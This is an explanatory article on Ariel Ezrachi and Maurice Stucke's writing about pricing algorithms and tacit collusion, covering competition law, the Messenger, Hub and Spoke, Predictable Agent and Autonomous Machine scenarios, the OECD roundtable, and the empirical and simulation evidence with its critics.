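# Ariel Ezrachi's public writing on pricing bots and collusion

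## Cartels, tacit collusion and the four ways software might be involved

Ariel Ezrachi is a professor of competition law at the University of Oxford, where he directs the Centre for Competition Law and Policy. Since 2015, he and Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, have argued that pricing algorithms (software that sets a seller's prices automatically, often in response to rivals' prices) can keep prices high even when the sellers have no agreement. They first wrote for lawyers, and Ezrachi has since presented the argument to business readers, officials and the press. The University of Oxford's profile *Ariel Ezrachi* lists him as a member of the German federal government's expert committee on competition and AI. Columbia Business School's *Maurice Stucke* describes Stucke as a former prosecutor at the US Department of Justice and a former adviser to the Federal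 Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal competition law in the United States.

### What the law forbids

A cartel is an agreement between competitors to fix prices or otherwise not to compete. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between independent firms that restrict competition, and the European Commission describes cartels as the most flagrant breach of it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the US counterpart. American courts treat price fixing as illegal "per se", which means the prosecutor has to prove the agreement, but not that prices rose or that the deal was unreasonable. A price-fixing agreement is an offence even if it fails, and good motives are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the more lenient "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the business justification.

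Tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism, can leave customers as badly off as a cartel does. Prices stay above the competitive level because each seller anticipates how the others will react. The sellers make no agreement and need not even communicate. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each sell 1,000 gallons a day at a margin of 10 cents, for a profit of $100. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other is slow to notice, the first might sell 1,500 gallons at a margin of 8 cents and make $120. If the other matches the cut within minutes, both still sell 1,000 gallons but make only $80. When both owners expect a quick response, neither cuts the price.

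Tacit collusion can be hard for an outsider to distinguish from a cartel. In its public guidance on price fixing, the FTC gives the example of local petrol stations that all raise prices by the same amount at the same time. It says this could be price fixing or independent responses to the same market conditions.

The usual argument for punishing cartels but tolerating tacit collusion comes from a dispute about pipe couplings. Several manufacturers had published identical price lists, and a competitor asked the court to infer an agreement. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, declined. Breyer (1988), in *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*, saw only firms that had each decided to copy the price leader. A firm that charges more than the leader may lose customers, and one that charges less may provoke the others to match it, reducing everyone's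 profits. Breyer did not think such pricing desirable, but to remedy it a court would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its rivals were likely to react, and he could not see how a judge would word or enforce that order.

The same opinion contains an exception for "basing-point pricing", in which every firm in an industry quotes freight charges as if it shipped from one fixed place, say Chicago, wherever its factory really is. The formula lets each firm work out what its rivals should be charging any customer, and so detect secret discounts. US agencies have banned the practice even where firms drifted into it without a traditional agreement, because in this case they believed they had a workable remedy, which was to order firms to stop using the formula. Much of the later argument about pricing algorithms is about whether they are more like the freight formula or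 more like ordinary alertness to what competitors are doing.

In *US v. Topkins*, Mehra (2016) traces the dispute over whether a violation should require an agreement back almost half a century, to Donald Turner and Richard Posner. Turner held that there was no violation without an agreement, and American law still follows him. Posner considered the agreement a legal formality, separate from whether consumers had been harmed.

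### The four scenarios of 2015

In their April 2015 working paper *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke sorted the possible roles of software in collusion into four categories, which can overlap. For each, they asked what evidence of an agreement there would be, what part intent would play, and whether anyone would be liable.

| Scenario (2015 name) | Agreement between sellers | Intent | Liability, in the authors' view |
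|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong evidence | Plays a limited role | Illegal per se |
| Hub and Spoke | Mixed evidence | Helps to show purpose and likely effect | Per se or rule of reason |
| Predictable Agent | No evidence | Shows motive and awareness | Possible, under Section 5 of the FTC Act or Article 102 |
| Autonomous Machine | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear |

### Messenger: the Topkins case

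In the Messenger scenario, people form a cartel and use software to run it. The program applies the agreed prices, watches for cheating and punishes it.

David Topkins did almost exactly this. He was a director at a California company that sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, Amazon's site for outside sellers. His company and its competitors used off-the-shelf pricing software, which collected rivals' prices and applied rules the seller had set. The Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), describes what happened between September 2013 and January 2014. Topkins and his co-conspirators first discussed prices with other poster sellers and agreed to fix them. They then adopted specific pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement, and Topkins wrote the code that made his company's software follow the agreed prices. They later exchanged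 information on prices and sales to check that the scheme was working.

In the plea agreement, the Department of Justice and Topkins put the affected sales at $575,000, and the government agreed to recommend a fine of $20,000, the bottom of the range. According to the agreement, prosecutors would have had to prove at trial that the conspiracy existed, that Topkins knowingly joined it, and that it affected interstate commerce. None of these elements involves software, so the offence would have been the same if the sellers had fixed their prices by hand.

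The case still drew attention because it was the Department of Justice's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy in e-commerce. In the press release, *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the head of the antitrust division promised to pursue wrongdoing "in a smoke-filled room or over the Internet using complex pricing algorithms". Ezrachi and Stucke used his statement as the epigraph of their working paper, which Mehra dates to 8 April 2015, two days after the charge. Mehra considers the explicit agreement legally familiar but the automated price-setting unprecedented. The department later charged an online retailer, Trod Ltd, and an executive named Aston in the same investigation.

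The 2015 paper mentions Topkins only in its introduction. Its worked example of a Messenger is an older case against US airlines, which the government accused of negotiating fares through their shared computerised fare system. An airline would attach a future start date to a proposed increase, wait to see whether the others filed the same fare with the same date, and withdraw or amend the proposal if they did not. This example is less clear-cut because the bargaining itself went through the computers, and in a footnote Ezrachi and Stucke describe the exchange as having helped *tacit* collusion. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) put Topkins first in the law-review version, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, and Fisher (2025) still treats it as the primary case of sellers who expressly agree to collude and use an algorithm as the tool.

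### Hub and Spoke: one supplier, many sellers

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors' prices are aligned through a shared third party, the hub, which may be a wholesaler, a platform or a software company. Lawyers call each seller's agreement with the hub vertical because the seller and the hub operate at different levels of trade. A court must decide whether these vertical agreements together amount to a horizontal agreement, meaning one among the competitors.

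The idea is much older than pricing software. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a 1939 Supreme Court case in which a cinema owner approached eight film distributors one by one, telling each that the others were receiving the same invitation and that the plan required all of them to take part. The Court held the distributors liable even though they had never met as a group.

Their software example in 2015 was Uber, whose algorithm sets fares for many drivers who might otherwise compete on price. The 2017 version adds a plainer example, in which several firms send their cost data to the same outside adviser, and the adviser suggests or sets the most profitable price for each. The sellers in each example share a pricing service, but they have not necessarily agreed with one another to fix prices.

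The outcome depends on the algorithm's design and purpose. If the supplier built it to help its users collude, the authors expected courts to treat the arrangement like any other cartel. If not, an authority would have to show harm under the rule of reason, and might have to examine how the algorithm works in detail to do so. Evidence of intent matters because it helps to show whether the users wanted a convenient tool or a common price.

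American officials drew a similar distinction in a 2017 note to the OECD, which Ezrachi and Stucke quote in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020). Competitors may have made an unlawful agreement if they sign up separately to one algorithm on the common understanding that all the others will use it too, but probably not if they adopt it independently and unknowingly. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that this does not cover a firm that chooses its rivals' algorithm on its own initiative, knowing that this will make prices easier to align.

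### Predictable Agent: separate programs that react to one another

Here each firm writes or buys its own program and sets it to follow price rises, match price cuts quickly and penalise any rival that undercuts. The firms have no common supplier and don't communicate, but each knows that if the others do the same, prices may settle above the competitive level.

Ezrachi and Stucke describe this as conscious parallelism on two levels, first among people as they choose how to configure the software, and then among the programs in the market. They imagine a market with a few sellers who cannot see one another's prices well enough to sustain tacit collusion. When the sellers move to automated pricing, which requires visible, digital prices, that obstacle disappears. In the 2017 version, they compare this to a blackjack table where one player brings a computer to count cards and the others then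 want one too, without anyone having to propose it.

Section 1 and Article 101 do not apply because there is no agreement. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which is hard to apply to a group of rivals unless a court is willing to call them jointly dominant. In the United States, the authors looked to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair practices and does not require an agreement. But the FTC lost two cases of this type in the 1980s, *Ethyl* and *Boise Cascade*. Under the *Ethyl* test, it would have to show either that the firms had agreed, at least tacitly, to use some device for avoiding competition, or that their conduct was oppressive, for instance because they had an anticompetitive purpose or no legitimate business reason of their own. A firm that buys pricing software nearly always has a legitimate reason, because the software is cheaper and faster than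 a team of pricing managers.

This is why intent matters so much in the Predictable Agent scenario. Ezrachi and Stucke use a securities case to illustrate good evidence of intent. In 2014 the trading firm Athena Capital Research paid a $1 million penalty over an algorithm code-named Gravy, which manipulated closing prices on the NASDAQ exchange and which staff discussed in emails as "owning the game". The analogy is limited because Athena was one firm manipulating a market, not several firms keeping a price high. Ezrachi and Stucke also concede that other companies will read about Athena and be more careful about what they write in emails.

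The one preventive tool competition authorities have is the power to block a merger that would make tacit collusion more likely, even though the collusion itself would be lawful. Ezrachi and Stucke cite this power in 2017 to argue that the law already regards tacit collusion as harmful. But merger control does not help when the market changes because everyone has bought new software.

### Autonomous Machine, later the Digital Eye

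In the last scenario, the firm gives its software a goal, such as maximum profit, and a rule against illegal conduct such as price fixing. The program then learns by trial and error, without instructions to follow anyone's prices. It may settle on high prices that rivals' programs match. The developers can foresee tacit collusion as one possible result, but cannot say when it would arise, how long it would last or how likely it is.

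Ezrachi and Stucke had no commercial case in 2015. They illustrated the technology with Google's Deep Q-network, which had learned to play old Atari games from experience, without instructions for each move. They renamed the scenario Digital Eye in the 2017 version, and by 2020 its full title was "Artificial Intelligence, God View, and the Digital Eye", but its substance hardly changed. In the 2020 article they still treated it as a future development, while describing the Predictable Agent as something companies could already do.

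The authors called liability unclear for the Autonomous Machine, where there is neither agreement nor intent, and they were more cautious about it than their later reputation might suggest. They considered holding a firm liable once it became aware that its software was coordinating with others, much as the law punishes people who go on handling money they suspect to be criminal. But they pointed out that a firm whose profits rise may be unable to tell coordination from lower costs or cleverer discounting, and may be unable simply to switch the system off. They wrote that one might favour no liability, but warned that leaving this gap would invite firms to exploit it.

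This scenario differs from the Predictable Agent only in the developers' state of mind, so the boundary between the two is unstable. If experience showed that a certain kind of learning program usually leads to high prices, a firm that installed one could no longer call the result unforeseeable.

### What is ordinary and what is new

The Messenger scenario is legally ordinary, and Hub and Spoke is mostly so. Software may make such arrangements easier to run and harder to detect, but existing law already covered them, and by 2020 Ezrachi and Stucke could report broad agreement about both. The dispute was over the other two scenarios, Predictable Agent and Autonomous Machine. Tacit collusion was already familiar and already legal, but Predictable Agent added the claim that software could produce it in markets where people could not have sustained it, and Autonomous Machine added the claim that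 software could do so without anyone intending it. The old categories have survived the debate. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, still organises the American law around agreement, single-firm use, hub and spoke, and intent. Ezrachi and Stucke used the word "collusion" for all four scenarios, although two of them involve nothing that a court would currently call an agreement.

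## What Ezrachi wrote and said for readers outside law journals

Ezrachi and Stucke presented their argument to managers in "How Pricing Bots Could Form Cartels and Make Things More Expensive", which the magazine *Harvard Business Review* published on 27 October 2016. This description is based on later works that cite the article, not on the article itself.

The most specific citation of the article is by Ezrachi and Stucke themselves, in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), a background note for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose officials meet to compare economic policy. They cite the article for the point that a computer does not fear detection, fines or prison, and does not respond in anger, and they use this to explain why prices should be more stable when algorithms set them. The part about anger is easy to follow, since a manager who takes a rival's discount personally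 may start a price war that hurts both firms. The part about fear is less convincing, because managers who collude tacitly break no law and have no penalty to fear, and people who form a cartel can still go to prison even if an algorithm sets the prices.

The economists Clark and Ershov (2023) also cite the magazine article in a footnote in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, alongside an OECD paper, a report by a British expert panel and a joint study by the French and German competition authorities.

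Most of Ezrachi's essays and interviews cover subjects other than pricing bots, chiefly the power of the largest online platforms. The clearest exception is an interview from a month before the article.

### The ProMarket interview of September 2016

ProMarket is a blog about competition and special interests at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. On 23 September 2016, it published the first half of an interview with both men, *Is the Digital Economy Much Less Competitive Than We Think It Is?* (ProMarket, 2016). Pricing algorithms come up in two of the nine answers, both Ezrachi's.

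When asked how data and artificial intelligence could hurt consumers, Ezrachi named three kinds of harm and put collusion first. He said that "under certain market conditions", which he did not list, algorithms could monitor the market, follow competitors' price rises and punish any seller that departs from the new price. He then returned to the Uber example to show how what he called a hub-and-spoke cartel might develop. Drivers cannot discount from the fare the algorithm sets, so as Uber gains market power and more drivers rely on it, prices across the industry are likely to align. Ezrachi added that he and Stucke had nothing against Uber.

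These are the Hub and Spoke and Predictable Agent scenarios of 2015, though Ezrachi didn't use those names and left out most of the law. In the working paper, whether an arrangement like Uber's was illegal depended on the algorithm's purpose and effects, but in the interview he called it a cartel without elaborating.

The other two harms he described took up much more of the conversation. In "behavioural discrimination", a seller uses personal data to work out which emotion or bias will make someone buy, and the most that person would pay. Ezrachi distinguished this from ordinary price discrimination partly because it also makes people buy more. The "frenemy" problem concerns super-platforms, his and Stucke's term for the few online companies through which others must reach their customers. Apple and Google run the systems that independent apps depend on, but they also offer their own apps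 and may favour them. Stucke spent several answers on the related question of how a search engine could let its results get worse when its rivals are one click away.

Ezrachi returned to pricing when the interviewer asked about price comparison websites. He said these sites help people find a better deal, yet many products now show similar prices. He wondered whether this was the competitive price or a higher one, which might come from alignment between algorithms or from contracts in which sellers promise a website not to charge less elsewhere. He left the question open. Similar prices alone could not have answered it, and the same is true in the FTC's example of petrol stations that raise their prices together.

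Near the end, the interviewer mentioned the 2015 work on computers that collude tacitly, but only to introduce a question about digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and Ezrachi's answer was about the assistants. The second half of the interview appeared on 26 September and dealt more directly with collusion. In their summary on ProMarket's *Platforms* page, the editors say the two men discuss how competition authorities can mitigate collusion.

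Ezrachi was already giving platforms a prominent place in a 2016 talk to officials at UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. In his slides, Ezrachi (2016) quoted *The Economist* comparing the profit margins of a handful of Silicon Valley giants to those of the nineteenth-century robber barons. He listed competition law, privacy law, help for customers and measures taken before any harm occurs as possible responses.

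### Spring 2017: from pricing bots to platforms

Ezrachi and Stucke discussed price fixing in an interview for the podcast *Cited* early in 2017. The Oxford Faculty of Law said in its February announcement, *How Online Retailers Ripped You Off This Holiday* (2017), that they would discuss how data, game theory and behavioural psychology had created new opportunities to fix prices. It said the two foresaw a future in which "algorithms dramatically inflate prices".

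ProMarket interviewed the pair again around a conference on economic concentration in Chicago on 27–29 March 2017. This time, collusion appears only in the editors' introduction. The editors summarised the earlier papers as arguing that network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people use it) raise barriers to new competitors and so enable "big platforms" to collude. In the 2015 working paper, however, the firms that might collude were mostly ordinary sellers, such as airlines or poster shops, and fast software and visible prices helped them do so.

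In the 2017 interview, Ezrachi and Stucke talked about super-platforms, and none of the five answers is about collusion or pricing software. They talked in particular about a "nowcasting radar", a dominant company's ability to spot potential rivals early from search queries, posts and emails. Google and Apple, for example, control the app stores and know immediately when users download a competitor's app. A dominant company can then buy the newcomer or make it harder to find. The idea comes from *Big Data and Competition Policy*, which Stucke wrote with Allen Grunes, not from his work with Ezrachi on algorithms.

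In May 2017 they had an obvious opportunity to return to the subject. The *Antitrust Chronicle* is Competition Policy International's online periodical for people who work in competition law and economics. Its editors ask for short, lightly cited pieces and warn contributors against "long ponderous law-review articles". In the letter that opens its issue *The Algorithms Have Landed!* (2017), the editors asked whether authorities should spend scarce resources on tacit collusion by algorithm, or whether this was like looking for an oasis in the desert.

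Stucke and Ezrachi (2017) discussed tacit collusion in one sentence of *Looking Up in the Data-Driven Economy*. They wrote that big data can enable some online sellers to collude tacitly and engage in behavioural discrimination, and referred readers to their 2016 book, *Virtual Competition*. The rest of the essay is about suppliers. Its title refers to the complaint that authorities look "down" from the platforms at the prices consumers pay, when they should also look "up" at the people who sell to the platforms or through them.

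The authors described two kinds of company that harm suppliers. The "e-monopsony" is a dominant online buyer that can push down what it pays. Their example is a bookseller that charges readers for a whole e-book but pays the author only for the pages they read. The "e-scraper" copies other companies' content instead of buying it. On scraping, they discussed the FTC's investigation of Google, whose rivals accused it of taking their content and threatening to remove them from its search results when they protested. FTC staff considered the conduct anticompetitive, but the commissioners closed the case in 2013 after Google promised to stop.

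They supported the argument about books with an Authors Guild survey, in which full-time authors' income from writing fell from $25,000 in 2009 to $17,500 in 2015. The figures do not show that a dominant bookseller caused the drop. The last page is mostly about news, elections and democracy, and they do not mention pricing software again.

Other contributors took up the editors' question. Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa, wrote about how algorithms help suppliers coordinate. Paul Johnson, an economist, argued that algorithms could weaken or strengthen competition, depending on the facts. Dylan Ballard and Amar Naik asked how far existing American doctrine covered the new technology, and Salil Mehra warned that overzealous prosecution could deter useful automation. In an interview in the same issue, António Gomes, head of the OECD's competition division, called the risk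 of more collusion "very real" but acknowledged that only a few cases offered evidence of coordination between algorithms. Gomes announced a roundtable on the subject for June, with Ezrachi on the panel.

### The OECD roundtable of June 2017

Ezrachi spoke at the roundtable on 23 June 2017 to officials from national competition authorities. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) paraphrases his remarks. The roundtable was the one public appearance from this period in which he discussed pricing algorithms at length, and he was more careful there than in the interviews.

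He presented three scenarios instead of four. The first two, a "classic" cartel that uses technology and a hub-and-spoke arrangement, had already appeared in 2015. The third, which he called "tacit collusion on steroids", roughly corresponds to the Predictable Agent. He said it required a transparent market with few sellers, similar products, no powerful buyers and no threat of new entrants, and that most markets do not meet these conditions. He did not include the self-taught software of the Autonomous Machine scenario as a separate category. The European Commission's delegation, rather than Ezrachi, raised the possibility of algorithms colluding without explicit instructions.

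The main disagreement was about whether the law had a gap. BIAC, the business advisory committee to the OECD, had written that it was not convinced there was one. When the chair, Frédéric Jenny, put this to Ezrachi, Ezrachi replied that competition law was designed to catch agreements, not to condemn firms for reacting rationally to their market. For him, the question was whether algorithms could change markets enough to create a new problem. He was wary of the obvious remedy of stretching the word "agreement" to cover the new cases, because this might damage legal certainty and economic analysis. BIAC answered that nobody could tell whether there was a gap without knowing how big the problem was.

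Jenny then asked the American delegates about firms that hand their pricing to a provider whose algorithm takes account of what competitors are doing. The Department of Justice said it would look for evidence of a conscious commitment to a common scheme, such as company documents showing that a firm knew its competitors were using the same algorithm. Ezrachi responded with a hypothetical case in which a provider has the best pricing algorithm on the market and advertises it everywhere. Every firm knows about it, and it is rational for every firm to buy it.

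This is a good objection to relying on knowledge as evidence. In Ezrachi's case, all the firms know that their rivals probably use the algorithm, but they would know this whether they wanted high prices or just good software. An authority would need more evidence to show that they had committed to a common scheme. The department's reply was also fair. It said that it had no information on how many cases would fall into the supposed gap, and that algorithms often make prices more competitive.

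Ezrachi proposed several countermeasures. An authority could audit algorithms to check whether they tend to align prices. It could also build what he called a collusion incubator, in which it would run its own algorithm, try to reproduce the prices seen in a real market, and learn what instructions produce them. Another idea was to make algorithms wait before matching a competitor's price, which would restore the reason to cut prices for the two petrol stations in the earlier example. Ezrachi also suggested sponsoring new entrants, and algorithms that work on behalf of consumers.

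Avigdor Gal, a data scientist on the panel, disagreed about audits. He preferred to examine the data that goes into an algorithm, because it is easier to study than the workings of the program.

The OECD secretariat's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) described the enforcement gap as a matter of continuing debate and advised authorities to act cautiously. It added that the roundtable had found only a few regulatory measures that might work against tacit collusion, and that many of these would probably harm competition. The secretariat did think some delegations had presented evidence that automated pricing made tacit collusion easier. Part of this evidence was a European Commission inquiry in which about half of online retailers said they tracked competitors' prices, most of them with software. This shows that the tools were common, but retailers also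 track prices to undercut one another.

### Later essays and interviews

After the roundtable, Ezrachi's writing for general readers went back to platforms. In a 2018 chapter for a ProMarket e-book, *eDistortions*, Ezrachi and Stucke listed four ways in which dominant platforms distort the online economy. Platforms let quality decline, including privacy protection. They also extract wealth from users and suppliers, harm other companies, for example by making independent apps harder to find, and develop innovations that work against consumers. The list does not include collusion, and the chapter mentions pricing only in the sense of one company charging different people different amounts.

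Four years later, in another CPI piece, *Toxic Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2022) mentioned pricing algorithms once, as a risk their earlier work had brought to policymakers' attention. The piece introduced their book *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation*, which began with a request from the European Commission in late 2017 to study innovation in the digital economy. They argued that the largest technology companies suppress inventions that threaten their profits and encourage ones that extract value from users. ProMarket's author page for Ezrachi lists the *eDistortions* chapter, two pieces on platforms and one on the political use of competition enforcement, but nothing on pricing bots. He also discussed platforms with students in the Oxford Undergraduate Law Podcast's *Regulating 'Big Tech' with Professor Ezrachi*.

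Others continued the public discussion of pricing algorithms. Under the heading *tacit collusion*, the editors of the ProMarket blog list an article by Gabriele Bortolotti on rental software in Seattle and one featuring Antonio Capobianco, deputy head of the OECD's competition division. In October 2023, Stucke testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on housing about RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software to property managers. In *Written Testimony of Maurice E. Stucke*, Stucke (2023) told the senators that he and Ezrachi had raised the risks of algorithmic collusion in their articles and 2016 book, and that enforcers and policymakers "began taking notice" afterwards.

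Ezrachi's college goes further. Pembroke College, Oxford's profile *Professor Ariel Ezrachi* calls the work "central to policy discussions" at the OECD, the House of Lords and several competition authorities. Both accounts come from interested parties, though the OECD's invitation to the roundtable is independent evidence that officials were paying attention. Neither account separates the influence of the public writing from that of the academic papers. The few public pieces that dealt with pricing bots at any length appeared within about a year of each other.

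Ezrachi returned to the subject on 7 August 2025 in an episode of *Antitrust Code*, a podcast from the competition-law publisher Concurrences. He and Capobianco discussed themes from a book on international cartels, including how algorithms may help firms coordinate, tacitly or explicitly. Participants at the 2017 roundtable had disagreed about whether there was an enforcement gap, but Concurrences, in its description of the episode, takes it for granted that enforcement "remains limited" and presents the conversation as an attempt to explain why.

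## The argument premise by premise, with the objections

Ezrachi and Stucke made their fullest case to policymakers in the May 2017 background note for the OECD roundtable. They relied on four premises. Online, sellers can see one another's prices at once. Software can match a discount instantly, so the discounter gains nothing. As a result, prices in some concentrated markets with similar products settle above the competitive level without an agreement. Finally, competition law has no clear remedy.

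Ezrachi and Stucke did not expect this to affect "every (or even most) markets". Besides the conditions that Ezrachi listed at the roundtable, customers must buy often and in small amounts, since one large order might tempt a seller to undercut the rest. In their 2020 article, they added that high prices must be more profitable than competing for volume. Their boldest claim was that algorithms might extend tacit collusion to markets with five or six sellers. They quoted a rule of thumb that it is common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more.

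### Why a fast response discourages discounts

The earlier example of two petrol stations did not specify how quickly a rival must respond. Suppose they share sales of 100 litres an hour at €1.50 a litre, and the petrol costs them €1.00 a litre. Each sells 50 litres and earns €25 an hour. If one cuts its price to €1.40, it wins all the sales and earns €40 an hour until the other matches it. After that, both earn €20 an hour.

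Over 12 hours, a station that leaves its price alone earns €300. If it cuts the price and its rival takes six hours to respond, it earns €360, so the discount pays. If the rival responds instantly, it earns only €240. The discount breaks even if the rival takes three hours to respond.

Speed also reduces the loss from raising prices first. Suppose both stations charge €1.40 and one raises its price to €1.50. It sells nothing until the other follows, losing €20 an hour. If that takes three hours, it needs another 12 hours at the higher price to recover the €60. With software, it could try the higher price for a few seconds and withdraw it if the other station didn't follow. In the 2017 note, Ezrachi and Stucke concluded that companies may now need seconds, rather than days, to signal an increase.

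But the other station has a reason not to follow, because it earns €40 an hour while only its rival charges the higher price and €25 if it raises its own price too. It will follow only if it expects the rival to lower its price again otherwise. Two owners who have watched each other for years may understand this, but many of the critics doubt that two programs would.

Florian Dorner, a researcher at ETH Zurich, agrees that speed can stabilise collusion, but points out in *Algorithmic Collusion: A Critical Review* (2021) that firms in competitive markets match price cuts too. The second station in the example is choosing €20 an hour over nothing. Dorner thinks a response is much stronger evidence of attempted collusion if it costs the firm that makes it, as when a station answers €1.40 with €1.05. So an authority that finds software matching discounts within seconds can't tell from this alone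 whether the sellers are colluding.

Software can spread a price increase. In a 2018 case that Ezrachi and Stucke describe, the European Commission found that consumer electronics manufacturers had restricted the prices of online retailers that sold at low prices. Many other retailers used software that automatically matched those prices, so the restrictions affected the wider market. The case involved illegal price fixing between manufacturers and retailers, not tacit collusion.

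### What the petrol studies show

The note's main evidence comes from three places where governments published petrol prices to help drivers. In Chile, stations had to post their prices on a government website from 2012. Ezrachi and Stucke cited a working paper in which margins rose by 10% on average. The published version, *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure* (Luco, 2019), put the increase at 9%. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, in areas where drivers searched most for cheap petrol.

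In Germany, five companies sold about 65% of the fuel. Station owners used to drive past their competitors several times a day to note prices, and rivals generally followed an increase within three to six hours. The government then required stations to report every price change in real time and passed the data on to consumers. According to the study cited in the note, petrol prices rose by 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents a litre and diesel by about 2.

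Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) later studied the same German reform in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices* and found that it lowered prices instead. In a 2020 draft, Martin estimated that German consumers would do best if they could see the prices of only 20% of stations. If they could see fewer, prices would fall further, but more drivers would end up at stations that suited them less well.

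Publishing prices lets both drivers and competitors see a discount, which helps reconcile these results. A discount wins more sales when drivers can see it, but competitors who can see it match it sooner. The balance between these effects depends partly on how many drivers check prices. The Chilean results fit this explanation well.

From 2001, fuel companies in Perth, Western Australia, had to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and then keep to them for 24 hours. Around 2010 the market leader, BP, began raising prices on Thursdays, and its competitors gradually joined in. The six main sellers took 12 years from the start of the scheme to reach a stable pattern. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested that algorithms could make such coordination easier, but the example fits poorly with their premise about speed, because no station in Perth could respond to a discount until the next day. Elsewhere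 in the same note, they give Western Australia's rule as an example of a delay that might weaken tacit collusion.

The three studies test price transparency, mostly in settings where people rather than algorithms set the prices. A more recent petrol study also complicates the premise about transparency. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025), Byrne, de Roos and colleagues examined a market where one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition weakened and margins rose. They explain that a firm that cannot see its rivals' prices is, in effect, committed to its own prices.

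The best field evidence on pricing software itself is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises it, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. One would expect this pattern from tacit collusion, which needs both sides to take part. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted software from sudden changes in their pricing, so they could not examine the programs' strategies directly.

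### Whether sellers need to communicate

The economists Ulrich Schwalbe, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis objected that sellers rarely manage to coordinate without communicating. In laboratory experiments, people who cannot talk find it hard to keep prices high once there are three or more of them. Many different high prices could be stable, and everyone has to settle on the same one. Dorner adds that firms with different costs must also work out how to divide the gains.

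Ezrachi and Stucke replied in 2020, mostly with legal arguments. European and American courts accept that firms in concentrated markets can keep prices high without communicating. Richard Posner once thought this improbable, but in a 2015 ruling on text-message prices he accepted that companies might have decided independently that they were better off charging more. Ezrachi and Stucke argued that if the economists were right, courts could treat parallel high prices as proof of secret communication, and innocent firms would have to show they had never talked.

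That is an uncomfortable consequence, but it is weak evidence of how often tacit collusion happens. A court that dismisses a case because the plaintiff has not ruled out tacit collusion hasn't found that it took place.

Their factual arguments are better. Laboratory subjects play for a few hours, while real competitors have years to learn each other's habits. Ezrachi and Stucke also cited an experiment in which a program played 600 rounds against a human. The two chose how much to produce and could not communicate, yet they reached almost full collusion after about 400 rounds, while pairs of humans took about 800. However, the experiment had only two players, and the researchers had designed the program to induce cooperation.

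Some suppliers also advertise that their software can prevent price wars. The Danish company a2i Systems sold pricing software to petrol stations, and in one test the stations that used it earned margins 5% higher than those of a control group. Better predictions of demand could produce the same gain, so the figure doesn't establish collusion.

### Programs that learn for themselves

Much of the technical criticism concerns programs that work out their own strategy. Dorner noted that one system needed more than 40 years' worth of training data to master a set of Atari games. A shop could hardly let a program experiment with real prices for that long, and a simulation might not capture how its competitors would react. He also pointed out that a program can see a rival's price without understanding the reason for it. If a competitor cuts its price because demand has fallen, a program that mistakes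 this for cheating may start a price war.

Gautier, Ittoo and van Cleynenbreugel reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 ProMarket article, *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet*. Ittoo had commented on the technical parts of the 2017 note. They thought it unlikely that firms were using the most sophisticated methods, which are hard to tune and often leave out factors such as seasonal demand. In their view, simpler statistical methods combined with human judgement would be enough for most companies.

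They also questioned what the simulations had shown. Economists led by Emilio Calvano had found that programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, charged high prices, with temporary cuts when a rival undercut them. In 2020, Ezrachi and Stucke had used the group's early results, including a version with three programs. But other researchers, according to Gautier and colleagues, thought the high prices arose because the programs had failed to find the most profitable response. They interpreted the German petrol study in the same way, as a failure to compete rather than as collusion.

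Customers pay the higher price whether it comes from a program's mistake or from a profitable strategy, but the difference affects how long high prices might last. A better program would correct a mistake, but there would be no reason for it to abandon the most profitable strategy available.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two identical firms whose programs could see only market prices and their own profits. In 36% of runs, the programs learned to punish undercutting severely enough to make it unprofitable. When punishments did not support the high prices, undercutting was typically profitable, but only by hundredths of a percent. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 pricing periods, which would take more than five years at one price an hour but about five weeks at one a minute. Frick's market had steady costs and predictable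 demand, so he did not test for the accidental price wars that worried Dorner.

Experiments with language models have weakened the objection about training time, because these models do not have to learn pricing from scratch in a live market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Small changes to the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went. But according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, most research on algorithmic collusion still concerns two firms running the same algorithm. Real competitors may use different algorithms, and Ezrachi and Stucke's most ambitious claim involved five or six sellers.

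More automation does not always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms both set prices and bid for advertisements. If the algorithms also learn to bid less against each other, advertising becomes cheaper, and sellers may pass on some of the saving.

### Whether the law has a remedy

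Besides the FTC's power over unfair practices, Ezrachi and Stucke pointed to market investigations in the United Kingdom as a way the law could respond. In these investigations, the competition authority can impose remedies without proving an agreement. But an authority would first have to know that prices were too high. If every seller uses an algorithm, there may be no comparable market without algorithms to measure against.

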